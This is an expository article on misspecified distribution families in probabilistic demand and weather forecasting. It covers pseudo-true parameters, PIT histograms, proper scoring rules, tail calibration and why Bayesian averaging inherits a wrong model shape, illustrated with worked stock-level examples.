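# Choosing the distribution in probabilistic forecasts: the risk of a wrong shape and the use of flexible families

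## Predictive distributions and what it means to assume one

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution for an outcome not yet observed, instead of a single number. This distribution is called the *predictive distribution*. Meteorologists forecast wind speed and rainfall this way, the Bank of England does so for inflation, and retailers can do so for demand.

Forecasters very often get a predictive distribution by assuming a *distribution family*, a set of distributions that share one formula and differ only in a few parameters. The normal distributions are the best-known family. Their formula always gives a symmetric bell curve, and two parameters set its centre (location) and width (scale). Some families add *shape parameters*, which change the skewness of the curve or the weight of its tails. Forecasters can estimate the parameters from data, but they choose the family themselves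 and may choose a bad one. A model is *misspecified* if no parameter values make it equal to the process that produces the data.

### Next week's demand

Take a shop that must decide today how many units of a product to stock for next week. Most firms work with point forecasts, according to *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, but a point forecast of 100 units is not much help here. If 100 is the median, a shop that stocks 100 runs short about half the time. Suppose instead that the forecaster states a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. (Real demand comes in whole units and cannot be negative, so this is already an approximation.)

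The *density* $f(y)$ of that distribution measures how concentrated probability is near the value $y$. It is about 0.020 per unit at 100 and 0.012 at 120. The *cumulative distribution* $F(y)$ is the probability that demand is at most $y$, and $F(120)$ is 0.84. A *quantile* is the inverse, the value of $y$ that corresponds to a given probability. Demand falls below the 0.95 quantile, 133 units, with probability 0.95. Two quantiles form a *forecast interval*. The interval from the 0.05 quantile, 67, to the 0.95 quantile, 133, has a stated 90% probability of containing demand, called its nominal coverage. Its actual coverage is the share of weeks in which demand falls inside the interval, which can differ from the nominal coverage.

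Suppose a missed sale costs the shop 9.50 in profit and an unsold unit costs it 0.50. If the shop already holds $q$ units, one more saves 9.50 with probability $1-F(q)$ and wastes 0.50 with probability $F(q)$. Adding units raises expected profit until $F(q) = 9.5/(9.5+0.5) = 0.95$, so the shop should stock 133 units. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem and the answer the critical quantile. A shop that knew its demand distribution could compute the quantile exactly, but *A Conformal Approach to Feature-based Newsvendor under Model Misspecification* (2024) points out that the distribution is unknown in practice. The decision also depends on the upper tail, where the shop has the fewest observations.

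### Why forecasters assume a family at all

With ten weeks of sales records, the shop can expect only half an observation above the true 0.95 quantile, so raw frequencies cannot locate it. Assuming a family of distributions reduces the problem to estimating a few numbers. The mean alone fixes a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts, and the mean and variance together fix a normal or a negative binomial, as *Forecasting the Variance of Demand and Forecast Error*, a chapter of a textbook on intermittent demand, explains. Ten weeks are enough for a rough estimate of a mean and a variance.

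The common families are also convenient, because they have closed formulas for almost everything a forecaster wants to compute. *Parametric forecast distributions*, a reference page for the scoringrules software package, lists densities, cumulative distributions and forecast scores for families from the Poisson to the generalised extreme value distribution.

A family also supplies probabilities beyond the range of the data. If the shop has never sold more than 140 units in a week, the observed frequency of demand above 160 is zero, which is not a credible estimate of its probability. The normal forecast gives 0.13%, but this figure depends on the assumed shape. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails, gives 0.69% with the same mean of 100 and standard deviation of 20. That is about five times as much, and ten weeks of ordinary sales are hardly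 enough to distinguish the two curves.

*Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025), a paper on large pretrained forecasting models, explains that the benefit of assuming a distribution depends on choosing the right family. If the family is right, the variance of the parameter estimates approaches the Cramér-Rao bound, the smallest variance that unbiased estimates can have, as data accumulate. If the forecaster assumes a normal distribution but the data are skewed or heavy-tailed, this advantage disappears and the prediction intervals are no longer guaranteed to have their stated coverage.

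### From data to forecast: plugging in or averaging

The simplest way to use a family is to estimate its parameters and plug the estimates into the formula. If the ten weeks of sales average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the forecaster uses a normal distribution with those values, and the shop stocks 133 units. This ignores the uncertainty in the estimates, which Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, give as the reason to turn to Bayesian methods.

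A Bayesian forecaster starts from a prior distribution $p(\theta)$ over the parameters $\theta$ and updates it with the data $y$ to a posterior distribution $p(\theta \mid y)$, which gives more weight to parameter values that fit the data better. The forecast for a new outcome $z$ is then the *posterior predictive distribution*,

$$p(z \mid y) = \int f(z \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid y)\, d\theta .$$

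The predictive distribution averages the curves for all possible parameter values, weighting each by how plausible that value is given the data. For most models this integral has no closed form, so forecasters approximate it by simulation. It does have a closed form for the normal family with a flat prior on the mean and on the logarithm of the standard deviation. With $n$ observations, the result is a Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, centred on the sample mean, with scale $s\sqrt{1+1/n}$, where $s$ is the sample standard deviation.

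For the shop's ten weeks, that means nine degrees of freedom and a scale of 21.0, and the 0.95 quantile rises from 133 to 138. The five extra units matter because, even if demand really is normal, a shop that always applies the plug-in rule to ten weeks of data will meet demand in only about 92.4% of weeks on average, while the Bayesian rule gives exactly 95%. However, the Bayesian rule averages only over $\theta$ and keeps the formula $f$ that the forecaster chose.

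### Three sources of error

A forecast like the shop's can go wrong if the forecaster assumes the wrong family, such as a symmetric curve when demand has a long right tail. It can also go wrong if the model has the wrong dynamics or predictors, for example if it leaves out that sales rise before holidays or depend on last week's sales. Estimation error is another source of trouble, because ten weeks of data are too few to estimate a mean and a variance precisely.

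Estimation error does harm on its own, with the model entirely right. Prak, Teunter and Syntetos (2017), in *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted*, studied the plainest case, demand that fluctuates independently around a constant mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. They split each forecast error into the fluctuation of demand around $\mu$ and the error of the estimate $\hat{Y}$ of $\mu$. If the shop has to wait $L$ weeks for a delivery, the fluctuations partly cancel over the wait, but the error in the mean is the same every week and adds up. The variance of the total error is

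$$L\sigma^2 + L^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y}),$$

and textbook methods leave out all or part of the second term. For a wait of two periods, a planner who simply substitutes the demand variance needs 22% more safety stock (the stock held above expected demand) when $\hat{Y}$ averages four past periods. The correction falls to 8% with twelve periods and 2% with 52. Once the variance is uncertain as well, and demand is normal, Prak and colleagues found that the traditional approaches can set safety stocks up to 30% too low. *A Justification of Conditional Confidence Intervals* (2017) describes the same weakness in time series work, where intervals that disregard parameter estimation typically cover too few outcomes in finite samples.

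Simulations can separate estimation error from the error caused by a wrong model, because the true process is known. *Forecast Linear Augmented Projection (FLAP)* (2024) generated data from a vector autoregression, a model in which each series depends on the past of all the series, and compared forecasts from the true model, from the same model with estimated parameters, and from misspecified models. The gap between the first two is due only to estimation error, and it grew with the forecast horizon. The linear adjustment that the paper proposes significantly improved the misspecified forecasts but did not seem to reduce estimation error.

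More data reduces estimation error, as the figures from Prak and colleagues illustrate. But if the family is wrong, the estimates converge to pseudo-true parameters, and the forecast keeps the wrong shape however long the record grows. A *flexible family* can reduce this problem because it has shape parameters that allow skewness or heavy tails, but every added parameter must be estimated from the same ten weeks of data. Choosing a distribution is therefore mostly a trade-off between the error from a wrong family and the error from estimation. Wrong dynamics and predictors are a separate problem, but it can be hard to distinguish from a wrong family in practice, because a holiday peak that the model leaves out will look like a heavy right tail in the leftover errors.

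### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster sees only one number drawn from the true distribution of next week's demand, so judging a predictive distribution takes many forecasts and outcomes. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events given a probability of 10% should happen about 10% of the time. *Sharpness* is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, and it depends on the forecasts alone. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed maximising sharpness subject to calibration, a rule that most of the field now follows.

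The usual check of calibration uses the *probability integral transform* (PIT), the predictive cumulative probability at the observed outcome. If the shop sells 120 units, the PIT value of its normal forecast is $F(120) = 0.84$. When a forecaster always states the true distribution and that distribution is continuous, the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A hump in the middle of their histogram points to predictive distributions that are too wide, a U shape often to distributions that are too narrow, and a triangle to a bias in one direction.

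A flat histogram does not prove that the forecasts are good. Taylor (2020), in *A Strategic Predictive Distribution for Tests of Probabilistic Calibration*, constructed a forecaster whose forecasts are absurd but pass the test. Each week this forecaster draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then puts probability $u$ on an impossibly low value of demand and $1-u$ on an impossibly high one. Actual sales always lie between the two, so the PIT value is $u$ and the histogram is flat. Taylor concedes that a glance at the forecasts would expose the trick, but adds that nobody checks them when there are many methods or many series.

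### Scores

A *scoring rule* turns a predictive distribution and an outcome into one number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it *proper* if forecasting the outcome's true distribution gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other distribution does equally well. Under a proper rule, forecasters cannot improve the score they expect by reporting a distribution they don't believe. Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, emphasise that proper scores also assess calibration and sharpness together.

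The *log score* is the logarithm of the predictive density at the outcome:

$$\mathrm{LogS}(F, y) = \log f(y).$$

For the shop's forecast, the log score is $\log 0.0121 = -4.41$ if sales are 120 units and $-8.41$ if they are 160. Many authors reverse the sign and treat the score as a penalty, but here a higher log score is better. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to estimate parameters, uses the values with the highest average log score on past data. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is the expected log score that a forecaster loses by stating one distribution when another is true.

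The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) compares whole cumulative distributions:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\, dx .$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, which is the cumulative distribution of a perfect forecast. The CRPS measures the distance from that step, so lower is better. For a normal forecast with $z = (y-\mu)/\sigma$ the integral works out to

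$$\sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1) + 2\varphi(z) - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right],$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density. Sales of 120 give $z = 1$ and a CRPS of $20 \times 0.602 = 12.0$ units. Sales of 160 give 48.7. The score is in the units of the outcome, and for a point forecast it reduces to the absolute error.

Gneiting and colleagues simulated four forecasters whose PIT histograms all looked flat, although only one of them always stated the true distribution. Forecasters therefore need scores as well as PIT histograms. In each of 10,000 rounds, the simulation drew $\mu$ from a standard normal distribution and then an outcome from a normal with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and states the true distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always states the long-run distribution, a normal with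 mean 0 and variance 2. The unfocused forecaster mixes the true distribution half and half with a copy shifted up or down by one unit. The fourth forecaster, modelled on an example from Hamill (2001), switches at random between distributions that are too high, too low or too wide.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Mean log score | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
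| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | −1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | −1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | −1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | −1.75 | 0.78 |

Coverage barely distinguishes the four, while both scores put the ideal forecaster first and the climatological one last.

The two scores agree there, but they can disagree. The log score depends only on the density at the outcome and heavily penalizes a forecast that treated the outcome as nearly impossible. The CRPS also rewards probability placed near the outcome. Suppose a second forecaster gives the shop a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 40, and the shop sells 125 units. The narrower forecast has the better log score, −4.70 against −4.80, but the wider one has the better CRPS, 15.4 against 15.7. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*,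 note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with infinite data. Propriety guarantees only that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. If a forecaster assumes the wrong family, the true distribution is not among the candidates, so which candidate is best can depend on the score.

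## What a wrong distribution does to a forecast

If the forecaster assumes the wrong family of distributions, the forecasts settle on a wrong distribution even with thousands of weeks of sales data. We can work out which one with a short argument.

### Where the estimates end up

Write $g$ for the true density of demand and $f(y \mid \theta)$ for the density that the assumed family gives with parameters $\theta$. Maximum likelihood picks the $\theta$ with the highest average log score on past data,

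$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log f(y_i \mid \theta).$$

As $n$ grows, the law of large numbers takes this average to its expected value under the true distribution, $E_g[\log f(Y \mid \theta)]$. This step works whether or not $g$ belongs to the family. A set of lecture notes, Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), then splits the expected value in two:

$$E_g[\log f(Y \mid \theta)] = E_g[\log g(Y)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g \,\|\, f_\theta).$$

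The first term on the right is the expected log score of the true distribution, which does not depend on $\theta$. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. So the $\theta$ that maximises the left side minimises the divergence, and the maximum likelihood estimates converge to the member of the family with the smallest divergence from the truth. If the family contains $g$, that divergence is zero and the estimates converge to the true distribution. Otherwise it is positive, and the forecaster loses at least that much expected log score per forecast, however long the record.

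The limiting values are called the pseudo-true parameters. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, unified the theory and credited Berk and Huber with independently being the first to ask whether the estimates converge. Breheny (2025), in *Likelihood with an incorrect model*, lists the conditions for convergence. The main ones are that the expected log score is continuous in $\theta$ and has a single maximum, and that the sample average approaches it uniformly. If two members of the family are tied for closest to the truth, the estimates need not converge to either.

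"Closest" here means closest by the log score. Fitting the parameters by another proper score generally gives a different member of the family. However, Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020) note in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* that all proper scores lead to equally good forecasts in the limit when the model is right.

White also found that the standard tests are invalid under misspecification and gave replacements. The best known is the "sandwich" formula for the variance of the estimates, which many statisticians now want to use by default. Breheny reports that the statistician David Freedman doubted anyone should care how precisely they have estimated the wrong parameter. His objection is a strong one for forecasting, because a sandwich standard error describes how far the estimates may lie from their pseudo-true values but does not change any quantile of the plug-in forecast.

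### A normal curve fitted to heavy-tailed data

For the normal family the limit is easy to find. If the true distribution has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the expected log score of a normal forecast is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{v + (m-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

which is highest at $\mu = m$ and $\sigma^2 = v$. The closest normal is therefore the one with the true mean and variance, whatever the shape of $g$, provided the variance is finite.

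Now let the data come from a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Its variance is 3, so dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ gives a variable with unit variance, whose density is

$$g(y) = \frac{2}{\pi(1+y^2)^2}.$$

The closest normal is the standard normal, whose 90% interval runs from −1.645 to 1.645. Integrating $g$ gives the true probability of an outcome between $-a$ and $a$:

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arctan a + \frac{a}{1+a^2}\right).$$

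For $a = 1.645$ this is $\frac{2}{\pi}(1.0246 + 0.4439) = 0.935$, so the nominal 90% interval covers 93.5% of outcomes. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Nominal coverage | Normal interval | Interval with correct coverage | Actual coverage of normal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±0.67 | ±0.44 | 67.3% |
| 80% | ±1.28 | ±0.95 | 88.7% |
| 90% | ±1.64 | ±1.36 | 93.5% |
| 95% | ±1.96 | ±1.84 | 95.7% |
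| 99% | ±2.58 | ±3.37 | 97.9% |
| 99.9% | ±3.29 | ±7.46 | 98.9% |

Intervals with nominal coverage below about 96.4% are too wide, and those above it are too narrow. A 99.9% interval should miss one outcome in a thousand, but it misses almost eleven.

Both errors come from matching the variance. Outcomes more than three standard deviations from the centre make up 1.4% of draws from this t distribution but account for 40% of its variance, compared with 3% for a normal distribution. To have the same variance, a normal distribution must have a lower density than the true one near the centre and a higher density between about 0.6 and 2.8 standard deviations from it.

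For the shop, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the true 0.95 quantile is 127 units (1.36 standard deviations above the mean), while the normal forecast gives 133. The shop overstocks by about six units and meets demand in 96.7% of weeks. A hospital pharmacy with the same demand and a target of 99% would stock 147 units when it needs 152. At 99.9%, it would stock 162 and need 218. Whether the wrong family leads to too much or too little stock depends on the quantile the decision requires.

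Changing the width does not solve the problem. A normal with standard deviation 0.826 has a correct 90% interval, but its nominal 99% interval covers only 96.5%, which is worse than before.

The divergence in this example is 0.195. The Stanford notes give a divergence of $d^2/2\sigma^2$ for two normals with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $d$ apart, so the loss equals that from a normal forecast centred 0.62 standard deviations from the truth. Estimating the two parameters of a correct family from a thousand observations adds only about 0.001 to the expected loss. Convergence is slower than usual here, because the t distribution with three degrees of freedom has an infinite fourth moment and a single extreme week can shift the estimated variance noticeably. The estimates still converge as the data grow, but the divergence of 0.195 remains.

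### Skewed demand

Breheny's example is a normal distribution fitted to a gamma distribution with shape 4, which has a long right tail. If the gamma is rescaled to represent a product's weekly demand, with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 50, its 0.05 quantile is 34 units and its 0.95 quantile is 194. The fitted normal's quantiles are 18 and 182, so both are too low. Demand falls below the normal's lower quantile in 0.6% of weeks and exceeds its upper quantile in 6.8%, although the forecaster stated 5% for each. The normal forecast also gives negative demand a probability of 2.3%.

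Interval coverage can hide this. The nominal 95% interval runs from 2 to 198 units and covers 95.5% of weeks, but nearly all the misses are weeks of high demand. A shop that cares about running out should therefore count the misses above and below the interval separately.

### When the mean or the variance goes wrong too

In both examples the normal forecast had the right mean and standard deviation. This carries over to models in which the mean and variance change from week to week. The derivatives of the normal log density with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are

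$$\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{(y-\mu)^2-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^4},$$

and both average zero at the true mean and variance, regardless of shape. Bollerslev and Wooldridge (1992), in *Quasi-maximum likelihood estimation and inference in dynamic models with time-varying covariances*, used this property to establish that the estimates are generally consistent, meaning that they converge to the true values, when the model for the conditional mean and variance is correct. Econometricians call the method Gaussian quasi-maximum likelihood. It offers no such protection to a forecaster who leaves the holiday peak out of the mean.

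In large samples, a normal likelihood still recovers the mean and variance of skewed or heavy-tailed data. The claim in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that modelling such data as normal biases parameter estimates is therefore too strong for these two parameters, but the paper's warning about interval coverage is correct.

Other families give less protection against a wrong shape. Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984), in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, proved that a possibly wrong likelihood estimates a mean consistently if and only if it comes from a linear exponential family, such as the Poisson. So a shop that fits a Poisson to its sales will get the mean of 100 right. But a Poisson variance always equals the mean, so the fitted standard deviation will be 10 when the true one is 20. For a 95% target the shop would stock 117 units, which would cover demand in only about 80% of weeks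 if demand is in fact normal.

Fitting a heavy-tailed family can make even the forecast mean wrong. The simplest case is the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak, for which the maximum likelihood estimate of the centre is the sample median. When it is fitted to the gamma demand above, its mean converges to 92 and its standard deviation to 54, while the true values are 100 and 50.

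The Student's t likelihood has a similar weakness. With $\nu$ degrees of freedom and scale $s$, the derivative of its log density with respect to the centre is

$$\frac{(\nu+1)(y-\mu)}{\nu s^2+(y-\mu)^2},$$

which shrinks towards zero for very distant observations. With symmetric data the distant observations on the two sides balance. With a long right tail they do not, and the weeks that raise the true mean have too little influence on the estimate. Wang, Wooldridge and Xu (2024), in *Improved estimation of dynamic models of conditional means and variances*, warn that estimates of the mean and variance parameters are generally inconsistent if the t distribution is wrong, for instance because the data are asymmetric. Newey and Steigerwald (1997) had worked out when a non-normal likelihood still identifies the mean and the relative movements of the variance. It does so if both the assumed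 and the true distribution are symmetric, or if the conditional mean is zero throughout. Otherwise the model needs an extra location parameter.

Replacing the normal with a Student's t is therefore not always safer. It can improve the tails of a symmetric forecast, but when demand is skewed it may misplace the centre, which the normal would have placed correctly.

### Reading the error in a PIT histogram

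A forecaster who does not know the true distribution has to infer the error from past forecasts. Forecasters usually read a hump in the PIT histogram as a sign that the forecasts are too wide, and a U shape as a sign that they are too narrow. Both readings assume that the width is wrong by the same factor everywhere. The table shows the share of outcomes in each tenth of the PIT scale for three normal forecasts. In the first, the data are normal and the forecaster's standard deviation is 25% too large. The other two are the Student's t and gamma examples. Calibrated forecasts would have 10% in every row.

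| PIT value | Only too wide | Heavy-tailed data | Skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 5.5% | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 9.2% | 6.4% | 14.6% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 11.0% | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 12.0% | 13.0% | 12.0% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 12.4% | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 12.4% | 15.5% | 9.2% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12.0% | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 11.0% | 9.5% | 7.6% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 9.2% | 6.4% | 7.4% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 5.5% | 5.7% | 10.8% |

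The skewed case is recognisable from its lopsided shape, with a peak near the left end and a small rise at the right. The heavy-tailed case is easier to misread. With ten bins it produces a plain hump, and a forecaster who follows the textbook will narrow the forecasts, which makes the tails worse. The histogram doesn't show that the forecast's tails are too light, because the last bin starts at only 1.28 standard deviations and combines a region with too few outcomes and a region with too many.

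Finer bins distinguish the heavy-tailed case from a forecast that is only too wide. In the heavy-tailed case, the top hundredth of the PIT scale holds 1.37% of outcomes and the hundredth below it only 0.52%, so the hump has a spike at each end. When the forecast is only too wide, the top hundredth holds 0.18%. But seeing the spike takes a long record. Among 200 forecasts, the top hundredth would hold 2 outcomes on average if the distribution were right and 2.7 in the heavy-tailed case, a difference too small to detect.

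In practice, forecasts are sometimes wrong at only one end of the distribution. *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts* (2024), a study of neural networks that correct rainfall forecasts, found that the last bin of the histogram was overfilled, which showed that the networks' forecasts were slightly too narrow in the right tail. A single measure of flatness would not show this. *SimCast-S2S* (2026), also on rainfall, computes a chi-squared distance from the flat histogram, which can be large whether forecasts are too narrow or too wide.

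Forecasters can also check the tail directly. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) checks separately how often outcomes exceed a high threshold and how far they exceed it. The first check divides the actual frequency of exceedances by the forecast probability. In the Student's t example, this ratio is 0.65 at the normal forecast's 0.95 quantile, 1.37 at its 0.99 quantile and 6.4 at its 0.999 quantile, and it grows without limit further out. The second check computes PIT values from only the part of the forecast distribution above the threshold. Of the outcomes above the normal forecast's 0.95 quantile, 42% are also above its 0.99 quantile, while the forecast implies 20%.

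The ratio's change from below 1 to above 1 distinguishes a wrong shape from a wrong width. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) simulated standard normal data and normal forecasts with the wrong width. At a threshold of 1, the ratio was 0.63 when the forecast standard deviation was 1.5, and 1.34 when it was 0.85. With forecasts like these, the ratio stays on the same side of 1 at every threshold above the centre.

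*Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) points out that a flat histogram over all outcomes does not show that forecasts of extremes are calibrated either. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall histogram, as they did for the unfocused forecaster.

A PIT histogram cannot establish that the family is wrong, however. A Student's t distribution is a mixture of normals with different variances. If demand is normal every week but its variance changes, and the forecaster assumes a constant variance, the histogram can be identical to the one in the heavy-tailed column. It would then be better to keep the normal and model the variance. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) corrects forecasts with a neural network that takes account of such differences between them. The network receives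 each forecast's spread over the central half and over the central 90% as separate inputs, along with measures of asymmetry and tail length, so it can treat the centre and the tails differently.

### Why an average score can hide a tail error

The expected CRPS that a forecaster loses by stating $F$ when $G$ is true is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x)-G(x)\big)^2\,dx .$$

Far out in the tail, both cumulative probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so their squared difference is tiny even when one tail probability is ten times the other. In the Student's t example, the true distribution has an expected CRPS of 0.477 and the fitted normal 0.490, which is less than 3% worse. Nearly all of that gap comes from the centre, and less than 1% comes from the region beyond 2.1 standard deviations, where the normal's tails are too light. The average CRPS alone would give a forecaster no reason to suspect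 that the 99.9% intervals miss eleven times as often as they should.

Mogliani and Odendahl (2024), in *Density forecast transformations*, give an example from economics in which two forecasters predict growth over a year by adding up twelve monthly growth rates. One of them ignores the correlation between the monthly forecast errors and so understates the variance. With a monthly autocorrelation of 0.6, the forecast that accounts for the correlation scores about 7% better on the CRPS, but 15–18% better on scores that emphasise the tails.

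The log score is more sensitive. Of the 0.195 that the normal loses in the Student's t example, 0.122 comes from outcomes more than three standard deviations from the centre. But only 1.4% of outcomes are that far out, so a test on 50 forecasts has about an even chance of containing none. The average score will then miss most of the loss.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that any proper scoring rule can fail to detect arbitrarily large differences in tail behaviour. Suppose the true distribution is mixed with a very small share $\varepsilon$ of a distribution with much heavier tails. Far enough out, the heavy component determines the tail however small $\varepsilon$ is, but the expected score hardly changes. Allen and colleagues extended the result to whole classes of scores used together, and noted that scores weighted towards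 the tail have the same limitation.

This objection to scoring is weaker than it may appear. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) replies that the same construction works against ordinary features such as the variance, since a tiny share of a suitable distribution can give the mixture any variance. The obstacle is that the data contain too few observations from the heavy component. If $\varepsilon$ is one in ten thousand, 500 weeks of sales will contain 0.05 such observations on average, so there will usually be nothing for any method to detect. The Student's t example is less extreme because its tail errors already appear at the 0.99 quantile, where a few thousand forecasts are enough to reveal them.

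## Why Bayesian forecasts inherit the error

A Bayesian forecast averages over many parameter values instead of relying on one estimate, but every curve in the average comes from the family that the forecaster assumed. The averaging therefore does not allow for a wrong family. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities by likelihoods, so a shape with a prior probability of zero keeps that probability whatever the data are. *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (Martin, Frazier and colleagues, 2023) accordingly describes the predictive density as a summary of all uncertainty about the outcome, conditional on the assumed model and the prior.

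### Where the posterior settles

Take two parameter values, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Bayes' rule gives their log odds as

$$\log\frac{p(\theta_1 \mid y)}{p(\theta_2 \mid y)} = \log\frac{p(\theta_1)}{p(\theta_2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{f(y_i \mid \theta_1)}{f(y_i \mid \theta_2)} .$$

The prior term stays fixed while the sum keeps growing. On average, each observation adds the difference between the two Kullback-Leibler divergences from the truth, so the odds in favour of the closer value grow exponentially. Suppose the shop's demand follows the heavy-tailed Student's t with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the forecaster compares two wrong curves, a normal with standard deviation 20 and one with 22. The log odds in favour of 20 grow by about 0.0085 a week. The odds reach 2.3 to 1 after 100 weeks and about 5,000 to 1 after 1,000 weeks.

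Berk (1966) established that the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true parameters, and Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) worked out its shape in large samples. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) summarises their results: as the sample grows, the posterior narrows and approaches a normal distribution centred on the pseudo-true values. The Bayesian forecast then matches the plug-in forecast, including its wrong shape. More data reduces the influence of a badly chosen prior but generally not that of a badly chosen model.

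The width of the posterior can be wrong too. In large samples, the posterior's spread matches the sampling error of the estimates if the family is right. If the family is wrong, the sandwich formula gives the sampling variance, but the posterior variance still depends only on the curvature of the log-likelihood. In a normal model with variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior standard deviation of the variance is about $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/n}$. If the data come from a Laplace distribution, the estimated variance has a standard deviation of $\sigma^2\sqrt{5/n}$, which is 58% larger. A 95% posterior interval for the variance then contains the true value in only about 78% of large samples.

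Müller (2013) proposed replacing the posterior with a normal distribution that has the sandwich variance. Li, Wu and colleagues proved in *Risk of Predictive Distributions and Bayesian Model Comparison of Misspecified Models* that in large samples this never increases the expected Kullback-Leibler loss of the forecasts, and often lowers it. But when a forecaster fits a normal to Laplace data and predicts a second record as long as the first, their formulas imply that the log score improves by only about 0.26 in total. The wrong shape worsens the score by 0.072 for every outcome, or 72 over a record of 1,000. Correcting the posterior's width matters for inference about parameters but barely improves the forecast.

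### Heavy tails that come from a small sample

The Bayesian forecast from ten weeks of sales was a Student's t distribution, whose heavy tails come from uncertainty about the variance rather than from any allowance for heavy-tailed demand. Under the flat reference prior used there, the posterior distribution of $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ is chi-squared with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For any given $\sigma^2$, the forecast is a normal distribution centred on the sample mean with variance $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$, where the $1/n$ allows for uncertainty about the mean. Averaging these normals over the posterior for $\sigma^2$ gives the t distribution its heavy tails, which become lighter as $n$ increases.

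The table shows the resulting stock levels if the sample mean is 100 and the sample standard deviation is 20 in every case. The last row gives the levels that the heavy-tailed demand requires.

| Weeks of data | Degrees of freedom | Stock for 95% | Stock for 99% | Stock for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 147 | 182 | 257 |
| 10 | 9 | 138 | 159 | 190 |
| 30 | 29 | 135 | 150 | 169 |
| 100 | 99 | 133 | 148 | 164 |
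| 1,000 | 999 | 133 | 147 | 162 |
| True heavy-tailed demand | 3 | 127 | 152 | 218 |

With five weeks of data, the forecaster stocks more than enough even for the 99.9% target. With 1,000 weeks, the 99.9% stock level is 56 units too low. The extra data has removed the uncertainty about the variance that gave the forecast its heavy tails, so the forecast is now practically normal.

The normal model also does not use any evidence about shape in the record, because its forecast depends on the data only through the number of weeks, the sample mean and the sample standard deviation. Two records that have the same values for these three produce identical forecasts, even if one contains several weeks with sales above 200 and the other none. Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, work through the same model with Laplace data and a slightly more general prior,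 and also get a Student's t forecast that tends to a normal with the variance of the Laplace distribution.

### When the posterior does not concentrate

The theorems on concentration need stronger conditions when the model is misspecified than when it is right, and those conditions can fail in an ordinary regression. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014; shortened version published 2017) demonstrates this by simulation. Each observation depends on a fair coin toss. On heads, $x$ is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and $y$ from a normal distribution with mean 0. On tails, both $x$ and $y$ are exactly 0. The fitted models are polynomials in $x$, of any degree up to 50, with normal errors of constant variance.

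The best polynomial is a flat line at zero, which is among the candidates and has a substantial prior probability. The model's only mistake is to assume constant variance, when half the points have no error at all. Yet as the sample grows, the posterior moves to polynomials of higher and higher degree, which predict $y$ badly. The points at zero cause this failure even though they lie exactly on the right line. When Grünwald and van Ommen changed the simulation so that the variance was constant, standard Bayesian inference worked very well.

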